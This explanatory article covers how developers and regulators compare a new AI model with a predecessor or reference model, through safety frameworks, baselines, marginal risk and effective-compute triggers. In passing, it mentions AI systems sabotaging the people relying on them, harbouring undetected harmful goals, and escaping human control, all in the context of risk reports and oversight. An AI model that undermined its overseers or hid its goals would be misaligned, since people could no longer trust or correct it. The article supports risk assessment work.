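# Comparing a new AI model with its predecessor or a reference model to judge how much capability it adds

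## What does it mean to judge a new model by comparison with an older one?

AI developers release new models every few months, and testing each one from scratch for every serious danger takes time, money and specialist staff. Before a release, developers and regulators therefore often compare the new model with one they have already examined, or with a competitor's model already on the market, to judge whether it is more dangerous than the models people already use. The developer may be able to skip a full safety assessment if the difference is small, but may have to run one, add protections or inform a government if it is large.

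### How one model follows another

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of its day, so which models qualify changes as models improve. Developers build one in two broad phases. In pretraining, they train a very large network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by the chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, treats this phase as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. In post-training, developers then adjust the network so that it follows instructions, refuses certain requests and reasons at length before it answers.

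OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages of a model's development and deployment. In research, staff train and test the model inside closed computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, outsiders get access. A safety review takes place between stages. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, so a company may already be using a model before outsiders can compare it with another.

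A new model's gains can come from pretraining or post-training, which makes it harder to compare with its predecessor. Pachocki's essay gives OpenAI's scores for log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent milestone. But the commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to models that reason step by step. Comparing the two models on log-perplexity alone would have shown almost no improvement.

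### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies committed to policies of this kind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

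Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are fixed levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches a threshold needs better protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), tighter control over what users can get out of it, or both. If the developer cannot provide these protections, most of the frameworks commit it to stopping deployment or development.

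OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" level. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the Critical level for cybersecurity to an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, which puts the burden on showing that the model falls short of the threshold. OpenAI can also revise its thresholds, and eleven days later it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

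A comparison measures how much two models differ in capability, whereas a threshold is a specific level of capability. Developers mostly use the comparison as a quick check on whether the longer evaluation against the threshold is worth running.

### Marginal and absolute risk

The older model in a comparison is called the reference model. It may be the predecessor model, meaning the same developer's earlier model, usually the last one it released or fully assessed. It may also be another developer's model, such as a rival's product or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A baseline is a broader term for the state of affairs against which someone measures added capability or risk, and it need not be a model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible baselines, which are a company's own previous model, a competitor's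 model, human performance, and the state of the world at an earlier date. Which baseline to use is disputed.

Risk usually means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Absolute risk is the total, and marginal risk is the difference a model makes relative to a stated baseline. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company whose new system raises by 0.01% the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. To illustrate, we can read that as 0.01 percentage points and add our own assumptions that an attack would kill 100,000 people and that its yearly probability depends on which AI models exist.

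| State of the world | Chance of an attack in a year | Expected deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI models | 1.00% | 1,000 |
| Existing models available | 1.20% | 1,200 |
| New model released as well | 1.21% | 1,210 |

The absolute risk after the release is 1,210 expected deaths a year. The new model's marginal risk is 10 deaths a year compared with a world that already has the existing models. Compared with a world without AI, all AI models together, including the new one, add 210. A developer who reports 10 and a critic who insists on 210 can therefore agree on every number in the table while using different baselines. The absolute figure doesn't settle their disagreement, because 1,000 of those deaths have nothing to do with AI. The good argument for marginal risk is that it isolates what a decision changes. Williams and colleagues, who are critical of some uses of the idea,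 call it a sensible approach in general.

The two kinds of threshold overlap more than their names suggest. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools available in 2021. A fixed threshold like this includes a baseline that stays the same as models improve.

### A gain in capability is not yet a gain in risk

A capability gain is an improvement in what a model can do, which in practice means a higher score on some test. A risk gain is an increase in expected harm. People easily confuse the two, and a made-up case shows why the difference matters.

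Suppose a chatbot has ten million users and each year gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million, harming ten people. The developer replaces it with a successor that scores higher on every test and, because of better safeguards, makes the dangerous mistake half as often. Capability has risen, and expected harm has fallen to five people a year. The next year the developer leaves the model unchanged but makes the service free, and the number of users grows to a hundred million. Expected harm rises to fifty people a year, but comparing this year's model with last year's would not show the increase.

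Williams and colleagues say that accident risks, such as bad health advice and harm to users' mental health, probably grow with the number of people exposed. The kind of access people have also matters. OpenAI's framework also applies when the company lets customers fine-tune an existing model (train it further for their own purposes) or releases its weights, if the change makes the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable. The rule makes sense because someone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals and use capabilities it already had.

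Test scores can support a conclusion about risk only when the safeguards, users and terms of access have stayed roughly constant, or when someone has accounted for the changes separately.

### What developers and regulators use the comparison for

A comparison has practical consequences when a rule requires or permits something based on its result. A condition that requires someone to act is a trigger, and the most common trigger in safety frameworks starts a fuller assessment. Google DeepMind assesses risk at the first external release of a new frontier model, and again for later versions if they show meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, had staff check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Underrating the new model is the more serious error, because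 a dangerous capability can get through without anyone having looked for it, while a false alarm leads to some weeks of unnecessary testing.

Testers in a hurry are also more likely to miss a capability than to report one that isn't there. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it takes good prompts, suitable tools and sometimes extra training. So OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The older model's score is a lower bound too. If testers spent a month on the old model and three days on the new one, the gap between them will look smaller than it is.

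Developers can also use the same comparison to exempt a model from assessment. Under Anthropic's rule, a model below the "notably more capable" standard needed no further testing unless the company's responsible officer decided otherwise. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, compares its models with those of other organisations. If a G42 model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also allows lighter duties for models similar to one already accepted as safe. Using a comparison to exempt a model is riskier than using it to trigger an assessment, even when the calculation is the same, because a weak test with poor elicitation makes two models look alike, which is enough to exempt the new one. The developer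 should have to show that the models are similar rather than just failing to find a difference.

A third use is to justify weaker safeguards. Several developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with fewer of them, reasoning that the danger then already exists. The harmful mistake in this case is misjudging the reference model. Williams and colleagues describe how a company can overrate what its rival's model can do, or underrate protections the rival has not made public, and so weaken its own safeguards needlessly.

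Finally, a comparison can prompt a report or notification. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and someone has to compare the two versions to know whether that phrase applies. Signatories of the EU Code must update the safety report they give the European AI Office when they have reason to think that their case for accepting a model's risks no longer stands. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit such requirements. If a developer fails to report a jump in capability, the authority has to learn of it from an incident or the press. One needless report to a regulator does little harm, but a steady stream of them would make the important ones easy to miss. Needless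 public announcements could also tell malicious users which model would help them most, which they do not always know.

In each of these uses, the developer has a commercial interest in the more harmful error. If the measured gain in capability is smaller, the developer can do less testing, qualify for the exemption and avoid the report. If a rival's model looks more dangerous, the developer can use cheaper safeguards. This interest can affect the result without anyone cheating, because staff may stop checking once they have the convenient answer.

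### Why comparison is attractive anyway

The alternative is to estimate absolute risk, which almost nobody can do well for rare catastrophes. American aviation rules hold that failures which would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, a figure backed by decades of flying. AI has no comparable record. Suppose three years pass without an AI-enabled catastrophe, and the yearly probability of one is a constant *p*. The chance of three such years is (1 − *p*)³, which drops below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 63%, so three quiet years rule out very little. Ziosi and colleagues note that experts may have to estimate the probabilities by judgement where data are this sparse, and that the limits of this technique for frontier AI remain underexplored. Koessler and colleagues call present risk estimates "still highly unreliable" and advise companies to use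 them to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the thresholds when making decisions.

Differences in capability are much easier to measure. If two models attempt the same 200 tasks, and the old one solves 80 and the new one 110, the gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Testers can repeat the comparison as often as they like.

A comparison with an older model can show that risk has not changed, but it cannot by itself show how much risk has grown. If users and safeguards stay the same, and the new model matches the old one on every capability that bears on a given harm, then the risk is the same, even if nobody knows how risk depends on those capabilities. A finding of "no real difference" therefore applies to risk too, provided the tests covered all of those capabilities. If the new model is more capable, the change in risk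 depends on how strongly risk responds to capability, which the comparison does not measure. Getting from "15 points better" to a change in risk requires a theory of how those points turn into harm. European transport regulation has long relied on equivalence to judge risk. Its GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one.

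Judging a new model against an older one requires choosing what to compare it with and deciding how big a step it represents. Both choices have become pressing. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Perplexity would be one of the common measures, and companies could build more powerful systems only with sufficient safeguards. Pachocki had already listed perplexity's drawbacks, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reprinted. He noted that laboratories test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. He also expects that as scores approach the unknown limit of what anyone could predict, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

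## How should the reference model be chosen?

Added capability is the difference between the new model and the reference model, so the result depends as much on the choice of reference as on the new model. Ziosi and colleagues call the industry's use of marginal risk "widespread and inconsistent" and note that developers rely on different baselines.

### The candidates

| Baseline | What it measures | Who can test it | Does it move over time? | What it leaves out |
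|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance, or no AI at all | What AI adds to human work, or replaces | Anyone who can recruit suitable participants | Slowly, as people's skills and tools change | How much of the gain earlier models had already delivered |
| Technology at a fixed date | The total gain since that date | Anyone in principle, but the old tools get harder to recreate | No | Which release produced the gain |
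| The developer's predecessor model | The step made by one release | The developer, and outsiders to whom it gives access | Yes, with every release | Any danger the predecessor already posed |
| A rival's released model | Whether the new model exceeds what customers can get elsewhere | Anyone with an account, but usually with the rival's safeguards on | Yes, when rivals release or withdraw models | Differences in users and safeguards between companies |
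| The best open-weight model | What the new model adds to abilities that nobody can withdraw | Anyone with enough hardware | Yes, and only upwards | How few people may be able to run it |

A rule that names a date or a particular model, such as one open-weight model, sets a fixed baseline. If the rule instead describes a role, such as "the previous model" or "currently available tools", the baseline changes when something new fills that role. A baseline defined as "the best open-weight model" can only rise, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

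Comparison with people makes most sense when a model will take over work that people do now. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which AI helps evaluate bids for a contract. Such decisions have no answer key, so the paper compares a pair of human evaluators to one human working with an AI model. Across 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with the AI. The paper interprets this as slightly better performance, but a difference that small on 200 cases is hard to distinguish from no difference. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct decision, because both evaluators can be wrong.

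For dangerous capabilities, testers can give one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets. The results depend heavily on who takes part, because a model that greatly helps undergraduates may do nothing for a specialist. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that comparisons with humans need more rigour and transparency, and provide a checklist for reporting them.

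A fixed date gives results from different years the same starting point, but researchers can recreate that starting point a little less accurately each year. To test what a novice could do with the tools of 2021, they need a search engine without AI summaries, a web without pages written by chatbots since then, and participants who haven't picked up useful knowledge from a chatbot since then.

The predecessor is the easiest reference to test well because the developer has its weights, can switch off its safeguards and can run both models under identical conditions. Outside evaluators can also make the comparison if the developer gives them access. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute compared an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version. Developers also use predecessors to argue about how a new model will behave. Anthropic's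 August *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier Anthropic models as part of its argument that severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals that nobody has detected, is unlikely in the newer ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case experience with a predecessor would be misleading.

A tester can access a rival's model only through a product, not the underlying network. If the product refuses a request, the tester may not know whether the model could have answered it. Counting refusals as inability makes the rival look weaker and the new model's gain look larger. Relying on the rival company's published claims can instead make the gain look smaller, because companies sometimes exaggerate their models' performance, as Williams and colleagues point out.

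Open-weight models remove much of this uncertainty, because anyone with the hardware can train away the refusals and measure what the model can do without them. However, Williams and colleagues note that moving from a closed model to an open one may take considerable effort, so some people who could misuse a popular chatbot would never get the open model running.

### One model, three gains

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company wants to know how much its new model could help a novice with dangerous laboratory work. Its testers use 200 harmless troubleshooting problems as a stand-in, and the model solves 62% of them.

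| Reference | Its score | Gain of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Novices using the tools of 2021 | 20% | 42 points |
| The company's predecessor model | 50% | 12 points |
| The best open-weight model | 58% | 4 points |

The company could truthfully announce any of the three gains. With 200 problems, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the 4-point gain can't be distinguished from zero, the 12-point gain is probably real, and the 42-point gain is clearly real.

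The company can use the 42 points to judge whether novices now have substantial help that they once lacked, and the 12 points to help decide whether its last safety assessment still applies. The 4 points suggest how much ability it would keep from the public by holding the new model back, assuming the people it worries about would find the open-weight model and manage to run it. If they would only use a well-known chatbot, the 4 points understate what the release would give them.

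A year later, the company's next model scores 70%, and the best open-weight model has reached 68%. The gain over the 2021 tools has grown to 50 points, but the gain over the predecessor has shrunk to 8 and the gain over the open-weight model to 2. Someone who saw only the two smaller gains would think that progress was slowing and each release mattered less, even though novices were getting more help than ever.

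A developer could easily publish the new model's score next to the scores of all its reference models, so that readers could calculate the gains themselves. A developer that publishes only one difference should at least choose the reference before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the one that gives the most convenient gain.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025), a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, groups the possible baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk. The label "pre-AI" is loose, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and is best understood as meaning a time before AI gave much dangerous help.

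Alaga and Chen reviewed the safety policies of AI developers and found that the policies do not consistently specify which type of baseline they use. Without that information, a statement that a model "does not significantly increase risk" could mean that the model is harmless or that it is about as harmful as what came before.

If developers move towards post-AI baselines, every new model could look safe as an increment while the risk from all models together becomes unacceptable. A post-AI baseline is a sound way to decide on one release because it isolates what that release changes, but it is poorly suited to reporting on safety to the public, who face the total risk.

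Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more transparent about the factors that drive risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Stating the baseline takes one sentence in a policy, and a developer has no good reason to leave it out. Reducing aggregate risk is much harder, because somebody has to decide what total is too high and no company controls what its rivals release.

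### What a baseline has to specify

Choosing between a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline leaves other questions open, some of which Koessler and colleagues list. One is whether a baseline with current AI systems should include the company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors. The choice can make a large difference. In the earlier invented case, 1,000 people a year would die in attacks without any AI, existing models raise the figure to 1,200, and a new model raises it to 1,210. Suppose that 150 of the 200 deaths due to existing models come from the company's own earlier products, and that the contributions simply add up. If the baseline includes only competitors' models, the company's models together add 160 deaths. If it also includes the company's earlier products, the new model adds 10, and a company that always uses this kind of baseline never has to account for the other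 150.

Koessler and colleagues also ask whether the baseline should include models that competitors are expected to release. They warn that this could lead each company to behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. For example, two companies might each be about to release a dangerous model. If each expects the other to go ahead and includes the other's model in its baseline, each will conclude that its own release adds almost nothing, and both will release. If each had excluded the other's future model, it would have found a large increase and had a reason to stop. Models already on the market are a firmer baseline because a company can't undo their release by holding back its own model.

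Other parts of their advice concern risk thresholds, which are limits on acceptable risk, but apply equally to baselines. A threshold must specify a period, a territory, a set of harms and a rule about causation. They suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would fall outside that window. They think the territory may have to be unlimited because people use AI services worldwide. For causation, they start from the legal "but-for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. They would probably narrow this test, for instance to direct effects, because any widely used product is remotely connected to very many harms.

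Some prefer to measure marginal risk, the increase over a world without AI, for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. When AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract, so the marginal risk equals the total risk.

Koessler and colleagues insist that developers state increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. With invented round numbers, if heart attacks kill a million people a year and sharks kill 20, a 5% rise means 50,000 extra deaths from heart attacks and one from sharks. Percentages also make a new model look safer when existing models have already caused more deaths. Ten extra deaths are a 0.8% increase if existing models have brought the total to 1,200, but only a 0.4% increase if they have brought it to 2,400.

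The same caution applies to test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% of tasks solved doubles the score and adds 2 points, while a rise from 60% to 66% increases the score by a tenth and adds 6 points. Neither the relative gain nor the point gain measures risk, but stating both scores prevents readers from mistaking a doubling from almost nothing for a large change.

### The wording in current safety frameworks

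OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the baseline for its "High" biology level as "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, keeps the same date in the second of its three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The wording is unusually complete because it specifies the people (novices with a basic technical background), the tools they would otherwise have, and the outcome (creating a known threat).

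The tiers on either side have no date. One way for a model to fall in the lowest tier is to offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". That standard can shift over time, because public information now includes a lot of AI-written text and search engines give AI answers. The highest tier has no reference at all and covers a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention.

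OpenAI uses another date for AI research. As quoted in the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches "High" for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". Fixing the year makes sense because researchers who already work with strong AI tools would notice less benefit from a slightly better one. But only OpenAI knows how productive its researchers were in 2024, so outsiders can't check the comparison. OpenAI may also change both dates in the framework rewrite that Axios reported.

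Anthropic fixes a year less firmly. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It concerns models that let a well-resourced team do work for which it would "otherwise" have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A footnote gives "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means, not as a strict rule. That world already has GPT-4 in it. The separate threshold for known types of weapon covers systems that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. It names no year, so a reader could take it to mean help compared with a textbook or with last year's chatbot.

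Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. The first uses a human baseline and is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is met if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace for reasons plausibly linked to automation. That earlier pace is the fastest Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Because the baseline covers several generations, one unusually good release can't reset it.

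Williams and colleagues quote the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025. All three compare a model with a baseline that has no fixed date. Microsoft considers what a model adds beyond currently available tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models", so its baseline clearly rises as open-weight models improve. Amazon looks for material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Its baseline may rise too, depending on whether "existing tools" include other companies' AI models, which is unclear from the wording. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also refers to other publicly available models, but in a clause about adjusting security.

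Meta's wording is the most demanding. It sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model reaches the critical level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This applies the but-for test to a single model, and that test has a well-known weakness when more than one cause is sufficient. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same month, and either model would be enough for a certain attack. The attack could still happen if either model were missing, so neither uniquely enables it and neither reaches the critical level.

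This problem also arises in law. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions hold every owner liable. Meta could avoid the problem by asking whether a model could enable the scenario, regardless of what else is available, but Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies its test in practice.

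Some thresholds don't name a reference model. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It explained that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on many "well-protected" systems without a human directing the details. A rival's release can't change whether a model meets that description. The threshold can still shift, because what counts as "well-protected" depends on how good defences are at the time, and defenders use AI too.

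### When the usual reference is missing or unsuitable

If a comparison is meant to show that an earlier assessment still applies, the reference model must be one that was assessed. Suppose a company thoroughly tested model A, skipped the tests for model B because it was only slightly better, and now wants to skip them for model C because it resembles B. The resemblance doesn't establish how dangerous either model is, because B never had those tests. The company should compare C with A. Anthropic's earlier policy worked this way, using the last comprehensively assessed model as the reference. The EU Code sets its own legal conditions for a safe reference model.

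Going back to A can make C's gains look larger than they are if A is old. Testers have become better at elicitation, so a score from two years ago may understate what A could do. If the company still has A's weights, it can rerun the tests on both models with current methods. Otherwise, it should treat the old score as doubtful and run a full assessment of C.

The choice is also difficult when the most recent model was never released. In November 2026, OpenAI described holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If its next model were exactly as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra, comparing the two would show no gain, but outsiders would experience the full gain over the last model that customers could use. Matching a model that a company withheld for safety reasons is also not reassuring, and may be a reason to withhold the new one.

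The unreleased model can still be the right reference for decisions inside the company. If employees already use it daily, replacing it with an equally capable one changes the internal risks little. So the company needs to compare a new model with the last released model when deciding on external deployment, and with the model staff currently use when deciding on internal deployment. Outsiders can check the internal comparison only if the company publishes something about its unreleased models. Anthropic's August report has a section on how it covers them.

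Many developers sell a large model alongside a smaller, cheaper one, which complicates the choice of reference. A new small model may score well below its large sibling but far above last year's small model. The large sibling seems the natural reference if the company has fully assessed it and the small model is weaker at each dangerous capability, not just on average. In that case, users who already have the large model gain no new abilities from the small one. Each capability needs its own comparison because a small model trained later, with better methods, can overtake a larger one in a single field such as programming.

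The comparison should also account for the price of running each model. Suppose the large model succeeds at some harmful task in 30% of attempts and the small one in 5%, but the small one costs a tenth as much to run. A user can then make ten attempts with the small model for the price of one with the large model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so a user who can recognise a success does better with the small model. Testers should therefore compare the two models at equal cost as well as per attempt. If the developer plans to release the small model's weights but keep the large model on its own servers, the best existing open-weight model is a more relevant reference than the large model.

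## How large a step counts as a jump?

After picking a reference model, a developer has to decide how much better the new model must be to count as a jump, meaning a difference large enough to trigger further action. Capability rises more or less continuously, so no natural boundary separates a small improvement from a large one, and somebody has to set a threshold. The right threshold depends on what happens when a model crosses it. If the only consequence is a few more weeks of testing, a low threshold does little harm. A company that would have to stop a training run halfway will want better evidence first.

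Early safety frameworks drew the line with a number. By 2026 the leading developers mostly described it in words.

### The numbers developers wrote down

Anthropic's threshold is the best documented. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable." Version 2.1 (March 2025) spelled out the phrase. A model qualified if automated tests in areas that bear on risk showed at least a fourfold gain in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements, such as better prompting, had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment when neither condition was met. Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month.

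Anthropic allowed smaller increases in effective compute when the stakes were higher. If a model came out just under a capability threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. If a model needed better protection against theft than the company could yet provide, Anthropic promised not to train another of "comparable or greater" capability, which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute, so no increase was allowed.

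By most accounts, three other developers put numbers in their first frameworks. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute or every three months of fine-tuning progress. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, also chose a sixfold increase. These three figures are less certain than Anthropic's, and anyone relying on them should check the original wording.

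The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rules are no longer in force. Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026 with a test of whether a model is "significantly more capable". OpenAI's 2025 framework replaced the draft, and Google DeepMind also moved to a test stated in words instead of numbers. It is unclear whether NAVER still uses its figure.

### How effective compute works

Developers measure training computation in floating-point operations, which are individual arithmetic steps. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability because researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms. Effective compute accounts for this by expressing each improvement as the extra computation the old methods would have needed to match it. Under Anthropic's definition, a *K*-fold increase means that the new pretrained model does as well on the relevant tasks as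 the baseline model would have done with *K* times its training computation.

The simplest way to calculate the size of a step is to multiply the increase in computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model with twice the computation of its predecessor, using algorithms that need a third of the operations to reach the same performance. The old algorithms would have needed 2 × 3 = 6 times the predecessor's computation to produce this model. A sixfold step exceeds a fourfold trigger, so the model gets a comprehensive assessment. Counting only the operations would have given a twofold step, below the trigger. The result depends heavily on the efficiency gain, which staff have to estimate. If they had put it at 1.9 instead of 3, the step would have been 3.8, also below the trigger.

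Because Anthropic defined the measure by performance, staff can also work backwards from test scores. They train a series of smaller models with the old methods, each with more computation than the last, and fit a curve to the results. If the score rises by 4 points with each doubling of computation and the new model scores 10.3 points above the baseline, the step is about 2.6 doublings, which is again roughly sixfold (2^2.6 ≈ 6). The fourfold trigger is two doublings, or 8 points in this example.

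But if the curve actually rises by 6 points per doubling, the same 10.3 points amount to 1.7 doublings, or a step of about 3.3, and no assessment follows. The two calculations differ only in their estimate of how the old methods would have scaled, which comes from extending a curve to models larger than any the company has built with those methods.

The size of the measured step also depends on the choice of tasks. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. Suppose a model makes a ninefold step in coding and none in science. If the company weights the two equally and averages on a logarithmic scale, which suits multiples, the overall step is √(9 × 1) = 3. That is below the trigger, although the coding step alone is more than twice the trigger. Testers could avoid this by acting on the largest step in any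 one dangerous domain instead of the average. Anthropic called the method an open research question and kept the right to replace it.

The same document allows a translation of these multiples into time. In an appendix, Anthropic estimated how fast the field had been moving since 2018: computation for frontier models grew 4.2 times a year, algorithmic efficiency 2.8 times, and improvements after training added a further 3 times, the last by an informal estimate. Multiplied together, these give about 35 times a year. Pretraining alone accounts for 4.2 × 2.8, or about 12. At those rates, the steps in the early frameworks take this long:

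| Step in effective compute | At pretraining's pace alone (about 12x a year) | With post-training gains included (about 35x a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.4 months | 2.3 months |
| Fourfold | 6.7 months | 4.7 months |
| Sixfold | 8.7 months | 6.0 months |

Anthropic's fourfold step therefore corresponded to six or seven months of ordinary pretraining progress, close to the six months the company allowed for post-training. Each part of the rule implied roughly two comprehensive assessments a year.

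Because the two conditions were separate, a model could gain 3.9 times in pretraining and arrive just short of six months after the last assessment without meeting either. At a rate of three times a year, six months of post-training improvement is worth √3, or about 1.7 times. Together, these gains would put the model nearly seven times ahead of the reference, but it would be assessed only at the officer's discretion.

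### The rules that replaced the numbers

Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly released models every three to six months. If, between reports, it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. For a model that only its staff use, Anthropic must publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. This requirement always applies to a model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

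Anthropic refined the test in May and widened the comparison in version 3.4, released in July. A new public model now has to be significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public, either in a Risk Report or in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, and automated research. For internal models, the test is instead whether a model's misalignment or research risks could significantly exceed those already analysed.

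A jump now leads to a publication, whereas under the old rule it led to a comprehensive assessment that decided whether the existing safeguards were still enough. Anthropic still assesses its models, but the size of the step no longer determines when. The deadline for internal models also allows more time than it appears to, because the 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, not from the day its staff begin using the model. If Anthropic took two months after first use to decide, it could publish three months after first use and still meet the deadline.

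Anthropic also made a separate promise that uses a named model as its threshold. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page in February that the policy then in force required a special safety case for any model able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report, which analyzes the danger that a model might undermine the people relying on it, for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

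"Clearly exceeding" is as vague as "significantly more capable", but it causes less trouble because the reference model stays the same. People might argue over whether the first successor clearly exceeds Opus 4.5, but after two or three generations nobody could reasonably deny it. If the reference changes with every release, people can have the same argument about each new model.

The current rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no numerical threshold either. OpenAI's test for changes to an existing model is whether the earlier safety reports still reasonably apply. This usefully ties the size of the step to a purpose, since a small gain matters if it invalidates an argument in the old report, while a large one may not matter. Google DeepMind refers to "meaningful" new capabilities and a "material" increase in performance, which leaves its own staff to decide how large a step counts.

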